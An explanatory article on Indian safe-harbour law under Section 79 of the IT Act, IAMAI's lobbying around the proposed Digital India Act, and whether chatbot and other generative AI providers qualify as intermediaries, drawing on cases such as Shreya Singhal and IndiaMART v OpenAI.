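# IAMAI's lobbying on the Digital India Act and on safe harbour for AI services in India

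## What does Section 79 protect, and whom does IAMAI speak for?

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) is an industry body that lobbies the Indian government for internet companies. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main internet statute, is very important to many of those companies. It protects companies that carry or host other people's content from liability for that content if they meet certain conditions. This protection is called safe harbour. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes the detailed rules on what a company must do to keep it, and has also proposed replacing the whole IT Act with a new Digital India Act.

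### Intermediaries and originators

Section 79 protects only an "intermediary". The Income Tax Department's copy of the *Information Technology Act, 2000* defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or who "provides any service with respect to that record". Its examples are telecom and internet service providers, web hosts, search engines, online payment sites, auction sites, marketplaces and cyber cafes. Parliament inserted this wording through the 2008 amendment, which India Code publishes. Social media is not among the examples, but *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) explains that platforms fall under the general wording because they store and transmit what their users post.

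An "originator" is a person who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message, or causes someone else to do so. The definition excludes intermediaries.

Both definitions cover storing and transmitting, so they differ mainly in whom a company acts for. "Generates" appears only in the definition of originator, which is one reason the position of AI services is contested. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that an AI service's position depends on what the service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

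The definition of intermediary also applies "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company can be an intermediary for a user's holiday photos but not for a notice that it writes and publishes itself. In September 2026, the central government questioned whether Meta counts as an intermediary for the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026).

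### How the shield works

Section 79(1) frees an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it hosts or makes available, regardless of any other law in force. An explanatory note limits "third party information" to what a company handles as an intermediary, so the protection doesn't cover the company's own content. UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* reproduces the English text of the section.

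Section 79(2) then sets the conditions. The company has to pass one of two tests about its role:

- Under 79(2)(a), it only provides access to a communication system over which other people's information passes, or on which that information sits.
- Under 79(2)(b), it does not start the transmission, does not select who receives it, and does not select or modify the information in it.

Besides passing one of these tests, the company must observe "due diligence" under 79(2)(c) and follow any guidelines the central government prescribes. Much of the lobbying is about 79(2)(c). Removing Section 79 would take an Act of Parliament, but MeitY can add to the due diligence duties by amending its own rules.

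The test in 79(2)(b) fits a web host better than a modern social feed. A platform that decides which posts each user sees arguably selects both the information and the receiver. In November 2026 MeitY was considering whether to withdraw safe harbour from platforms that use algorithms to rank, recommend or suppress content. The idea was at an early stage and would need Parliament's approval, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) described the likely effect as liability for algorithm-driven content. The digital rights group SFLC.in (2026), citing an Indian Express report, added that the talks also covered giving the government advance notice of product changes. Officials' interest in changing the statute suggests they do not think its present wording clearly excludes ranked feeds.

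Under Section 79(3), a company that passes all of these tests still loses protection if it conspired in, abetted, aided or induced the unlawful act. It also loses protection if it fails to remove unlawful material "expeditiously" after receiving either "actual knowledge" of the material or notice of it from the government or a government agency.

### What counts as "actual knowledge"

The statute does not define "actual knowledge". If an emailed complaint is enough to give a platform that knowledge, the platform has to judge whether each complaint is legally sound, and it bears the risk of getting it wrong. The easiest response is to delete the content. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that many complaints are false and that platforms of all sizes often comply anyway. In one early study, most of the false claims came from businesses trying to harm competitors.

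IAMAI took this problem to the Supreme Court in a 2014 petition, which SFLC.in's *Internet and Mobile Association of India & Anr. v. U.O.I. & Anr* summarises. The petition asked the court to strike down all of Section 79(3)(b) and parts of the 2011 intermediary rules. IAMAI argued that its members provide platforms and do not create the content on them, and that the law gave them no hearing before they had to remove content. It contrasted Section 79, which had no procedure for restoring content, with copyright law, under which a host that receives a written complaint suspends access for 21 days and may then restore the work if the complainant has not obtained a court order. IAMAI also objected to vague categories such as "grossly offensive" content, and to a rule that, on its reading, made companies monitor their users proactively. The court admitted the petition, as afaqs!'s *Supreme Court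 admits IAMAI's writ against IT Act* reported.

The court ruled in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), a case that grew out of the arrest of two young women over a post criticising a city shutdown. The judgment is best known for striking down Section 66A of the IT Act, which had made "grossly offensive" messages a crime. The court kept Section 79 but narrowed the meaning of "actual knowledge", which, as Deepak (2015) reads the judgment, now means knowledge of a court order telling the intermediary to remove the material. A private person's request does not end the protection, as WILMap's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012* also notes. IAMAI did not get Section 79(3)(b) struck down, but its members gained protection from the kind of complaint that worried them most.

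The other trigger, notice from the government, remained in force. Deepak criticised this at the time because it lets the executive decide what is unlawful, ordinarily a judge's job. The same objection is now before the courts. The government sends takedown notices under Section 79(3)(b), many through an online portal called Sahyog. The social media company X, the comedian Kunal Kamra and others want judges to rule that the section gives the government no power to issue such orders. A single judge of the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's case, and X appealed.

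The central government wants the Supreme Court to hear all of these cases together, arguing that two High Courts have drawn opposite conclusions from *Shreya Singhal*. The Karnataka court upheld the takedown rule, while the Bombay court struck down a separate rule about a government fact-checking unit. The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime* doubts that the rulings conflict, since one rule deals with how a company removes content and the other with what users may not post. The Supreme Court nonetheless stayed the High Court cases on 22 July 2026 (Hindustan Times, *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal*, 2026). On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned its own cases indefinitely (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). For now, a company that ignores a government notice is taking a real legal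 risk.

### Due diligence under the IT Rules

The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules) expand "due diligence" into a long list of duties. The unsigned guide *Intermediaries* sets out the Rules' two tiers.

Rule 3 requires every intermediary to publish terms that forbid unlawful content, appoint a grievance officer, and keep records of removed content for 180 days. In the version the guide describes, a company had 24 hours to acknowledge a complaint, 15 days to resolve it, and 36 hours to take content down after a court order or government notice. MeitY has since changed the rule twice. Amendments in force from 15 November 2025 added safeguards meant to make takedowns transparent and proportionate, according to Digital India, a government website. A second set, in force from 20 February 2026, deals mainly with AI-generated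 content but also shortened the compliance deadlines, according to the law firm JSA's note *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026). Companies must now also remind users of the rules at least once every three months, according to SCC Online (2026).

Rule 4 adds duties for "significant social media intermediaries", meaning social media and messaging services with more than 5 million registered users in India. Each must have three officers based in the country, one responsible for compliance, one for dealing with law enforcement, and one for handling complaints. It must also publish monthly compliance reports, offer users a way to verify their identity, and run automated tools that look for child sexual abuse material and certain other content. A messaging service must be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or competent authority orders it to, which critics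 say is hard to reconcile with end-to-end encryption.

A company that fails in these duties may lose its safe harbour. The penalty can be out of proportion to the lapse, since a late compliance report could in principle expose a platform to claims over unrelated content.

### An example: the defamatory video

Suppose a user uploads a video to a large platform, falsely accusing a restaurant owner of poisoning customers.

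The user is the originator, and the owner can sue them over the video under ordinary defamation law. The platform stores the video on the user's behalf, so it is an intermediary for that video. It did not start the upload or edit the footage. If it has also met its duties under the IT Rules, and if ranking the video in a feed does not count as selecting the receiver, Section 79(1) protects it and a claim against it should fail.

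The owner then complains to the platform. The platform's grievance officer must acknowledge and deal with the complaint, and the platform may remove the video under its own terms. If it leaves the video up, the complaint alone does not remove its safe harbour, because under *Shreya Singhal* a complaint is not "actual knowledge".

Next the owner obtains a court order directing the platform to remove the video. The order gives the platform actual knowledge and starts the deadline in the IT Rules. If the platform complies in time, it keeps its protection, including for the weeks when the video was online. If it ignores the order, it loses protection for this video and the owner can sue it alongside the user. Losing safe harbour only removes a defence, so the owner would still have to prove in court that the platform is liable under defamation law.

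If the platform's staff had recut the video and added their own caption, they would have modified the information, and the platform's protection would have been doubtful from the start.

### Whom IAMAI speaks for

IAMAI was founded in 2004. In a 2024 submission to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), it described itself as a not-for-profit body with over 550 Indian and multinational members, from start-ups to established companies.

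IAMAI's members elect a Governing Council of 24 every two years on a "one member, one vote" basis, according to Telecom Live's *IAMAI announces newly elected governing council and office bearers for 2025–2027 term*. Payments companies hold the top offices for 2025–27. M.N. Srinivasu, co-founder of BillDesk, is chairman, Harshil Mathur of Razorpay is vice chairman, and Sameer Nigam of PhonePe is treasurer. Srinivasu succeeded Harsh Jain of the fantasy sports company Dream Sports, afaqs!'s *IAMAI appoints M.N. Srinivasu as Chairman* reported. The council also includes people from Visa, Revolut, MakeMyTrip, Times Internet and India Today, as well as IAMAI's president, Subho Ray, according to BestMediaInfo's *Kiran Mani, Vivek Malhotra among “all-alpha-male” IAMAI governing council members*. The IT Act lists online payment sites as intermediaries, so the payments companies also have a stake in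 Section 79, though presumably a smaller one than a video platform has.

Foreign technology companies are more visible in the policy work. Saurabh Singh, head of digital and AI policy for India and South Asia at Amazon Web Services, chairs IAMAI's Public Policy Committee, which shapes the industry's positions on digital regulation. His co-chairs come from the ride-hailing firm Rapido and the caller-identification service Truecaller, according to Mondal's *IAMAI names AWS’s Saurabh Singh as Chair of Public Policy Committee*. *India’s internet lobby gets new chiefs to shepherd digital policy* reports that Singh succeeded Vineeta Dixit of Spotify. Amazon's India head, Amit Agarwal, also once chaired IAMAI itself, according to afaqs!'s *Amit Agarwal takes over as New IAMAI Chairman*.

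Much of IAMAI's lobbying consists of written responses to proposals from ministries and regulators, based on comments from the members concerned. In its responses to TRAI, it tends to ask for more time (at least six months in one case), say that existing law already covers the problem, and prefer broad principles to detailed duties. It also works through specialist committees, press comments and events with public bodies, such as a rural innovation summit with the state development bank NABARD that appears in the news list on IAMAI's website. IAMAI is willing to sue the government too, as the 2014 petition shows.

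IAMAI's members do not always agree with what it files. In April 2023 it responded to a TRAI paper on whether telecom and broadcasting networks should come under common regulation. It opposed both that idea and regulating online services the way telecom companies are regulated. IAMAI noted on the first page that the telecom operators Airtel and Reliance Jio and the media group Network18 had "divergent views from those expressed in this document", but it did not say what those views were. The dissents in the 2024 submission were narrower. Airtel disagreed with keeping online video out of a national broadcasting policy, and Reliance Jio disagreed about who should regulate content and licensing.

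In the document from which the three companies dissented in 2023, IAMAI also argued that companies running networks are intermediaries, that they "cannot and should not have any say in the content" they carry, and that they would lose their intermediary status if they did. This is close to the test in Section 79(2)(b), though IAMAI was using it to keep the regulation of networks separate from the regulation of content. If the same standard were applied as strictly to social media, it would be awkward for any member that ranks and recommends posts. The three companies dissented from the document as a whole, so it is unclear whether they objected to this passage.

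## What did IAMAI want from the Digital India Act?

MeitY had just outlined the Digital India Act when IAMAI answered TRAI's paper in April 2023. IAMAI does not appear to have published a submission on the Act itself, so the best guide to its views is what it told regulators that year about AI, misinformation and telecoms. In those comments, it did not object to MeitY writing a new law, but it consistently asked regulators to impose few detailed duties.

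### What MeitY presented

MeitY presented its plan in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. In its slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), it argued that the IT Act dated from when India had 5.5 million internet users and one type of intermediary. By 2023 there were 850 million users and many types of intermediary. MeitY also listed gaps in the Act, including weak provisions on user rights, no rules for assessing high-risk automated decisions, and no single coordinated regulator.

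Under MeitY's "principles & rule-based approach", the Act would set out governing principles, and the government would supply the details in rules that it could update quickly. The Act could therefore be broad and the rules very detailed, as is already the case with Section 79 and the IT Rules. Light-touch, principle-based regulation, by contrast, sets broad aims and leaves the methods to companies. IT for Change, IPCIDE and nasscom's agenda for a roundtable that April, *Scoping a new law for India's digital economy* (2023), included the question of what guardrails MeitY's approach would need.

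MeitY proposed to define "high-risk" AI systems and create a legal and institutional framework for testing them. Testing would cover algorithmic accountability, security vulnerabilities, ad targeting and content moderation. MeitY did not say which systems would count as high-risk. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2023) expected rigorous requirements for developing and deploying AI, given its use in healthcare, banking and aviation.

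The slide on intermediaries mattered most to platforms. MeitY wrote that each class of intermediary needed separate rules and asked, "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" Scroll.in's *Centre is reviewing 'safe harbour' protections under Digital India Bill* reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for IT, said the government was reconsidering the protection.

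Chandrasekhar's ministry, MeitY, argued that safe harbour should be narrowed because both the platforms and the harms had changed. A law written for one simple kind of intermediary now covered social media, gaming and AI, and users faced newer harms such as doxxing and cyberstalking. MeitY acknowledged that platforms had begun to act but said this was not enough. In quarterly figures from the second half of 2022, WhatsApp had banned 9.72 million Indian accounts and YouTube had removed 5.6 million videos, about 30% of them from India.

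Those figures prove little because they don't show how much harmful content stayed up or whether safe harbour was the reason. MeitY criticised platforms for removing too little, but it also wanted to regulate their discretion over what they remove as fake news, on free speech grounds.

People at the time disagreed about whether MeitY meant to remove safe harbour. Sur (2023), in *Stakeholders Air Reservation Over Government's Plan to Remove Safe Harbour Provisions*, described its removal as a key feature of the proposal. Khaitan & Co expected safe harbour to survive, with different ongoing duties for different kinds of intermediary.

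### How to classify a platform

MeitY named several classes of intermediary, among them e-commerce, search engines, gaming, AI, video streaming, advertising technology and telecom operators. It did not explain how it would draw the lines between them. The think tank paper DeepStrat's *Classification of Intermediaries under the proposed Digital India Act* set out several methods, and the choice between them matters a lot to an individual company. Suppose an Indian company runs a video-sharing app with 20 million users:

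- By technical function, the app is a host, because it stores what its users upload. In the EU, whose Digital Services Act uses this method, a host can be liable if it fails to meet certain conditions. A contractor that only keeps temporary copies of the videos to speed up delivery would not be liable for storing them.
- By type of service, the app would come under rules for social media, which might deal with misinformation. If it let users sell clothes through their videos, rules for marketplaces might apply too, such as duties to deal with counterfeit goods.
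- By size, the app is well above the 5 million users at which the IT Rules add extra duties for social media. DeepStrat expected that threshold to date quickly and preferred a formula, citing the EU's line of 10% of the population. In India 10% would be about 140 million people, so the app would escape the extra duties.
- By risk, the answer depends on how people use the app. If companies use it for staff training, it might have few duties. If teenagers use it to watch strangers' livestreams, it might have to check ages.

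DeepStrat recommended using these methods together, starting with technical function, and adding a separate category for new technologies such as large language models.

IAMAI (2023) opposed dividing online services into sub-categories in its August response to another TRAI paper. It pointed out that shopping apps let users post photos and reviews, while social media platforms offer news and shopping. It saw no definitive test for separating a service's main features from its ancillary ones, and warned that regulating the parts of one app separately would fragment the internet. IAMAI was arguing against telecom-style regulation, but the same objection would apply to MeitY's plan for separate rules for each class. DeepStrat answered that a company can belong to more than one class. A large social media company may already have to follow advertising, gaming and financial rules.

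IAMAI also objected to classifying companies by size. In May 2023 it said that applying planned digital competition rules according to a company's size would affect the growth of large companies and limit that of start-ups. A start-up approaching a threshold does have a reason to stop or delay growing. But without a threshold, the duties must apply to every company, however small, or to none.

MeitY's draft rules for online gaming gave an early idea of how one class might be regulated. IAMAI complained that the draft had unclear definitions, onerous due diligence requirements and overlapping jurisdictions.

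IAMAI did support some distinctions, however. In April 2023 it told TRAI that cinema, television and streaming needed different content rules. It argued that a "one size fits all" framework would not work because cinema audiences watch together in public, while people at home choose each programme they stream. IAMAI seems to have favoured distinctions that kept stricter rules away from online services and resisted those that might add duties.

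### What IAMAI asked for in 2023

IAMAI made its clearest statement on AI that year shortly before MeitY's presentation. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, had drafted a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. In its February 2023 newsletter, IAMAI reported asking the centre to state that the standard applied only to AI in telecom products and equipment. It wanted AI in each sector left to regulators with expertise in that sector, and asked for a "light touch, risk-based and proportionally tailored" approach. It argued that strict standards would hold back growth and innovation because Indian AI was still at an early stage.

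IAMAI's position partly agreed with what MeitY proposed in March. Both wanted the government to regulate riskier systems more closely. They differed on who should regulate them, since MeitY was considering a testing framework in one national law and IAMAI preferred to rely on sector regulators.

In the same newsletter, IAMAI described its response to draft amendments to the IT Rules on misinformation, which it said went beyond intermediaries' existing duties. It recommended a self-regulatory framework instead, pointing to voluntary codes of practice in other countries. It argued that companies largely followed such codes because they were voluntary and let each company choose measures that suited its service.

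In its April submission to TRAI, IAMAI stated a more general principle: "No intervention without evidence of market failure or harm". IAMAI applied it to TRAI's case for regulating telecoms and broadcasting together. It said that the only market harm TRAI had cited came from a 2012 paper, and that only about 10% of Indian households with a television had an internet-enabled set. IAMAI also said that the IT Act and similar laws already regulated digital services adequately.

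IAMAI's claim that existing law was adequate was a defence against the telecom regulator, not opposition to the Digital India Act. In the same sentence, IAMAI cited the planned overhaul as evidence that the government intended to develop specialised law for digital services, and therefore as a reason for TRAI to stay out. In August it went further, warning that licensing online services under telecom law would "pre-empt" MeitY's work on the new Act. IAMAI seems to have preferred MeitY as its regulator, even with a new statute on the way.

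Other organisations were more direct about safe harbour. At an event held by the Broadband India Forum, a separate industry body, Meta's Sunil Abraham called it "core to the possibilities of the internet", as Sur reported. He wanted the new law to rely on self-regulation and co-regulation, and to avoid "executive discretion". Amrita Choudhury of the internet body CCAOI suggested light-touch regulation for emerging technology and some oversight of the state. IAMAI may well have agreed with much of this, since it had fought over Section 79 in court in 2014 and many of its members depend on the protection. But IAMAI did not make these statements, and its view on whether the Digital India Act should keep safe harbour can only be inferred.

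### Carriers that have a say over content

In April, IAMAI warned that network operators with a say over content "will lose their intermediary status". It was responding to TRAI's suggestion that telecoms and broadcasting were merging into one service.

IAMAI argued that streaming companies and network operators are fundamentally different businesses. Streaming companies create and distribute copyright works, and a copyright owner is entitled to control how those works reach the public. Network operators only provide the "pipelines" that connect businesses to consumers. IAMAI said that putting both under one law would treat unequal companies as equals and so violate Article 14 of the Constitution, which guarantees equality before the law.

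In November 2026 a senior official used very similar reasoning against social media, telling Business Standard that a platform whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress posts "is no longer just a pipeline to ferry such content". Such a platform is in a weak position by the standard that IAMAI set for network operators.

Platforms can point out that IAMAI was writing about network operators, and that the test in Section 79 is narrower than whether they have any say over content. The IT Rules also require large platforms to look for certain unlawful material, so MeitY cannot consistently expect them to be passive. Business Standard's *Why India may rethink social media safe harbour over algorithmic influence* (2026) explains that platforms can also argue that their users create the content and they only provide the infrastructure for sharing it.

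This reply is stronger for moderation than for ranking. A platform that removes child sexual abuse material is doing what the law requires, whereas it ranks posts mainly for commercial reasons. Still, a search engine has to rank results to be useful, and the IT Act expressly lists search engines as intermediaries. Ranking alone therefore can't take a company outside the definition of an intermediary, although the company must still meet the separate conditions for safe harbour.

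### The case for light-touch rules, and its critics

The case for light-touch rules rests partly on how quickly technology changes. IAMAI argued that a rigid definition ties the law to the circumstances in which it was written. It also expected heavier regulation to raise costs and reduce innovation. A broad principle can outlast a detailed duty, and a small company may find a cheaper way to meet it than a ministry would have prescribed.

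Supporters of safe harbour also argue that it protects speech. In *Safe harbour protection*, Dhawan recommends keeping it in the Digital India Act because he expects platforms without it to remove too much lawful content. Access Now's *Free expression is not safe in India* likewise warned that taking the protection away from larger platforms would encourage censorship.

These are good reasons to keep safe harbour, but they don't justify keeping its attached duties light. A precise duty can protect speech better than a vague principle, because a platform knows when it has done enough and can leave everything else up. IAMAI objected to vague content categories in 2014 and to unclear definitions in the gaming rules. Its members would face the same uncertainty under a law made up mainly of principles, unless regulators applied them leniently.

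A more obvious problem with voluntary codes is that they do not bind companies that refuse to join. One option between a voluntary code and detailed ministry rules is Australia's approach, which DeepStrat described. Industry writes a code in consultation with a commissioner, and legislation then makes it binding. Companies still help to design the measures, which is the benefit IAMAI emphasised, but the code also covers companies that would rather do nothing.

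IAMAI's demand for evidence of harm was reasonable in its dispute with TRAI, where the proposal would have reorganised two established industries. That demand is harder to apply to AI. Regulators may need to test a system to find out whether it is harmful, so they can't always wait for evidence before requiring tests.

IAMAI recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technologies under supervision, and said these would give regulators empirical information about the risks. But it wanted participation to be optional. Companies with risks to hide would be less likely to volunteer, so regulators would learn mostly about the safer systems.

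The sector-by-sector approach is the strongest part of IAMAI's case, because a banking regulator understands lending models better than a telecom standards body does. But it leaves a gap for general-purpose systems. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines, loans and school work has no single sector regulator, and each regulator might see only part of the problem.

IAMAI also argued outside telecoms that existing law was enough. When the government proposed guidelines on "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users, IAMAI said that consumer, data protection and IT law already covered many of them and suggested self-regulation. It may have been right about which practices were already unlawful, but existing prohibitions do not fix weak enforcement. MeitY included weak enforcement in its list of gaps in the IT Act, with no dedicated investigator and no fast way to resolve disputes.

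### From a new Act to an amendment

MeitY had planned to draft a bill, consult on it and then take it to the cabinet, but it does not appear to have published a draft. *Digital India Act*, a note by the law firm PSA Legal, found no clarity on when one would come out, and *Safe harbour exemptions available to intermediaries*, a 2024 Bar and Bench column, still described the Act as in the works. Some of the Act's subject matter has since moved elsewhere. In July 2026 MeitY's top civil servant said the government would begin drafting separate AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

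Officials returned to the question of safe harbour in November 2026, when they considered amending the IT Act to end blanket protection for platforms that rank content. One official asked Business Standard who should be responsible if a platform inadvertently showed explicit content to a child. The proposal was narrower than the 2023 slides and had a clearer rationale, because it focused on what a platform does with content.

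The reports differ slightly on who would keep safe harbour. The official who spoke to Business Standard said only peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with what users send would keep it. According to Free Press Journal's account of its report, The Indian Express also included internet service providers and telecom operators. In that case, IAMAI's telecom members would keep safe harbour while its social media members lost it, which would make it hard for them to agree on a common position. Neither version makes clear what would happen to marketplaces and search engines, which also rank what they show.

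A platform without safe harbour could face claims over a very large number of posts. Raj's *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms* gives the example of YouTube, where Google could not reasonably check every video before users see it. A platform might respond by recommending only content from trusted publishers. It might instead offer a feed in date order if that preserved its protection, but officials have not said whether it would.

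They were also likely to propose letting people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and non-consensual images of themselves. If ignoring such a request could cost a platform its safe harbour, private complaints would regain some of the legal force they lost in *Shreya Singhal*. An exception is easier to justify here than for most complaints, because the person in the image is well placed to say whether they consented, and delay can do lasting harm.

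The government may have motives besides user safety. The Indian Express reported that parts of the establishment were concerned that algorithms had amplified Opposition-led narratives, and said that Instagram's role in mobilising support for student protests in July had also played a part. Critics therefore have some reason to fear that the government would use greater liability to influence political content.

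Pressure also came from outside MeitY. On 15 October, the Supreme Court said that losing safe harbour was too drastic a consequence for routine non-compliance and too weak a deterrent against persistent violations, according to Free Press Journal. It called for proportionate penalties such as fines, with the loss of safe harbour as a last resort. That would address the all-or-nothing penalty in the present law without removing protection from every platform that ranks posts. In the opinion piece *Social media users also need a safe harbour*, Sahasrabuddhe (2026) called for rethinking an immunity that he traced to the era of bulletin boards.

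SFLC.in responded to the reports with a statement on 6 November. Tech Observer reported that earlier in the year it had opposed Rule 3(4), a proposal to make safe harbour depend on obeying MeitY's advisories. SFLC.in argued that platforms might remove lawful content pre-emptively to avoid losing protection. A platform without safe harbour would have even more reason to do so.

IAMAI's position on the November proposal is unclear. Business Standard's first report included no comment from IAMAI. An official told the newspaper that the government had received representations and some legal feedback, but did not say from whom. The official also said the government would consult stakeholders before amending the Act.

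## Is a generative AI service an intermediary?

Indian law has not settled whether the company that runs a chatbot can claim safe harbour for the text the chatbot generates. The question arises because that text is new, whereas a platform that ranks posts is at least handling material that its users wrote. The Calcutta High Court has leaned towards no without deciding the point. MeitY's position is that it depends on what the service does.

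### The arguments

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the restaurant owner from the earlier example, and the chatbot falsely answers that the owner poisoned customers. The user only asked a question, and nobody uploaded the accusation.

The argument against safe harbour is that the accusation in the model's answer is the provider's own content. An intermediary acts on another person's behalf, and Agrawal (2025) points out in *Unpacking MeitY’s Proposed IT Rules Amendments* that a prompt and its answer are separate records. The provider received the prompt on the user's behalf, but its model then composed something new from patterns in its training data. Section 79(1) protects only third-party information, so it would not cover the answer. Even if a court treated the answer as third-party information, the provider would have to show that it had not selected or modified that information.

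The argument for safe harbour is that the user writes the prompt and receives the reply, so the provider arguably neither initiates the transmission nor chooses who gets it. No employee reads or approves the answer. Mohapatra (2026), in *Generative AI*, sets out this view, in which the AI is a resource, the company provides it, and the user is the originator.

This argument works better for some prompts than for others. If a user tells the chatbot to write a review accusing the owner of poisoning people, and then posts it, the accusation is the user's and the provider resembles the maker of a word processor. If the user only asks a neutral question, it is odd to call them the originator of an accusation they had never heard. Safe harbour in that case would also leave the owner with nobody to sue, whereas with the video the owner could sue the person who uploaded it.

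Agrawal sets out another argument for the provider, that a model keeps learning from its users after release in ways the developer does not control. This describes most current chatbots poorly, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, and the developer decides when to retrain it and on what data. A developer can't predict each answer, but that is relevant to whether the developer was at fault, not to whose content the answer is.

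The word "generates" in the Act's definition of originator doesn't settle whether an AI provider is an intermediary, because the definition excludes intermediaries. A court has to decide that question first. It could read "any service" in the definition of intermediary to include writing text on request, though the Act's examples are mostly businesses that handle other people's records.

### What the courts have said

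Agrawal relies on a Delhi High Court ruling about Google's advertising business. In *Google Llc vs Drs Logistics (P) Ltd. & Ors* (2023), the company behind the trade mark "Agarwal Packers and Movers" complained that people who searched for its name saw advertisements for other movers. Advertisers could bid on keywords, including other companies' trade marks. Google's software then selected and ranked the advertisements based on the bids, advertisement quality and how many users were likely to click.

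Agrawal reads the ruling as finding that Google was the "architect of its programme", so automation did not make it a mere conduit, and that it lost safe harbour because it controlled the advertisements. He argues that if a service can lose protection by automatically choosing between existing advertisements, it should lose it more easily by automatically writing new content.

The judgment supports him less directly. Justice Vibhu Bakhru, writing for the two-judge bench, made the "architect" remark while deciding whether, under trade mark law, Google itself used the marks or only let advertisers use them. He turned to Section 79 some seventy paragraphs later, reasoning that Google in effect sold the trade marks as keywords, encouraged advertisers to use them, and selected who received the advertisements. He accepted that Google provided a service as an intermediary, but held that this did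 not protect an advertising business "dovetailed" with that service. These views were provisional, and Google would lose safe harbour only if its activities turned out to infringe the marks.

The ruling is still useful for AI because it shows that a company can have safe harbour for one service but not for another that it runs alongside. It also suggests that courts will not be persuaded if a company blames software that it designed and controls. But much of the reasoning on Section 79 was about selling keywords, and an ordinary chatbot answer involves nothing similar.

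The Calcutta High Court came closer to the question on 20 May 2026. IndiaMART, an online marketplace for businesses, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT deliberately left out links to its site while linking to rivals (Sourav, 2026, *ChatGPT Is ‘Originator’, Not ‘Intermediary’ Under IT Act*). OpenAI had excluded IndiaMART because it was on the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets". IndiaMART replied that the list had no force in India and that ChatGPT still gave access to others on it, such as Taobao and Shopee (CyberPeace, *Who Owns Visibility in the AI Era*). IndiaMART wanted the court to treat ChatGPT as an intermediary because intermediaries have legal duties, and it argued that ChatGPT's search feature made it one.

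Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order OpenAI to show the links. IndiaMART had not established even a provisional right to visibility on a private AI platform, according to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026). LiveLaw quotes him as saying that ChatGPT "creates and generates or at least in part is instrumental for developing content", which at first sight made it an originator. He acknowledged the competing argument that users supply the prompt and the intent. He called the question of ChatGPT's status "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial, which would need technical and expert evidence, according to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act*.

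The judge gave only a preliminary view, in a dispute mainly about missing links, so the headlines on JSA's and Sourav's articles make it sound more final than it was. An AI company should still take it seriously because it is a High Court's view on this exact question.

### Four kinds of service

The IT Act applies to each record separately, so the answer can vary within a single service. For example, a company that trains and runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT is probably an intermediary for the prompts and uploaded files it stores on users' behalf. When the chatbot lists links to websites, it works much like a search engine, which the Act names as an intermediary. But the company probably has no safe harbour for text the chatbot composes, because the company's own model selects every word. A summary of someone else's article is harder to classify, because the facts come from the article and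 the wording from the model.

If the company has no safe harbour, the restaurant owner could sue it without first getting a court order, which they would need before suing the platform that hosted the video. They would still have to prove defamation, and a false answer that only one person saw may have done little damage.

A site that hosts other firms' models has a much better claim to be an intermediary. When a developer uploads a model for others to download, the file is the developer's record and the site only stores it, as a web host would. The site would lose its protection if it ignored a court order to remove, say, a model made to produce sexual images of real people.

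Some sites also run the models on their own servers and generate answers to customers' prompts. Because another firm designed the model and the customer wrote the prompt, the site can argue that it did not select the answer's content. That argument weakens if the site adds its own instructions to the prompt or retrains the model. Someone harmed by the answer might instead sue the model's developer or a business that built an app on the model. The IT Act has no rule for dividing liability among these companies.

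An AI image editor starts with the user's own photo, which helps the provider's claim to safe harbour, but its purpose is to modify information. The claim then depends on who does the modifying. A user who drags a slider to brighten a photo is making the change with a tool. If the user types "make him look drunk", the idea is the user's, but the model determines how the face will look. A strict reading of Section 79(2)(b) would remove safe harbour in both cases, as well as for the simple filters that photo-sharing apps have offered for years. A court might avoid that result by treating changes that the user requests and accepts as the user's own.

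The user who makes and circulates a fake is the obvious person to sue. The provider is more exposed to liability if it markets its image editor for an unlawful purpose, such as undressing people in photos. It could then lose safe harbour because it induced an unlawful act, even if the court held the user responsible for the edit.

The last service is a chatbot built into a social network, which replies publicly when users ask it about a post. The network is an intermediary for the post. The reply is a new record from the network's own model, so its position is close to that of the standalone chatbot's reply, except that far more people may see it. Agrawal similarly says that Amazon may be an intermediary for its marketplace without being one for its shopping assistant, Rufus. The Google ruling supports treating the two separately.

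If a user copies the chatbot's false reply into a post, the network would be an intermediary for the post but probably not for the chatbot's reply, even though the words are identical and came from the network's own model. The network might have to remove the post only after a court order or government notice, but it could face a claim over the chatbot's reply immediately.

### A shield with duties attached

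An AI provider that counts as an intermediary gets safe harbour only if it carries out the duties in the IT Rules, which since February 2026 have included labelling AI content. A provider that is not an intermediary doesn't have these duties, but it has no safe harbour and can be held liable for its output under ordinary law. A small company with a harmless product might reasonably prefer that, while a large chatbot provider has more reason to want safe harbour because it may face claims over millions of answers.

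The government wants AI companies to prevent deepfakes and label what their tools produce, but the main penalty for breaking the IT Rules is the loss of safe harbour, which does not threaten a company that never had it. To bring AI generators under the Rules, MeitY has to treat them as intermediaries, which strengthens their claim to safe harbour.

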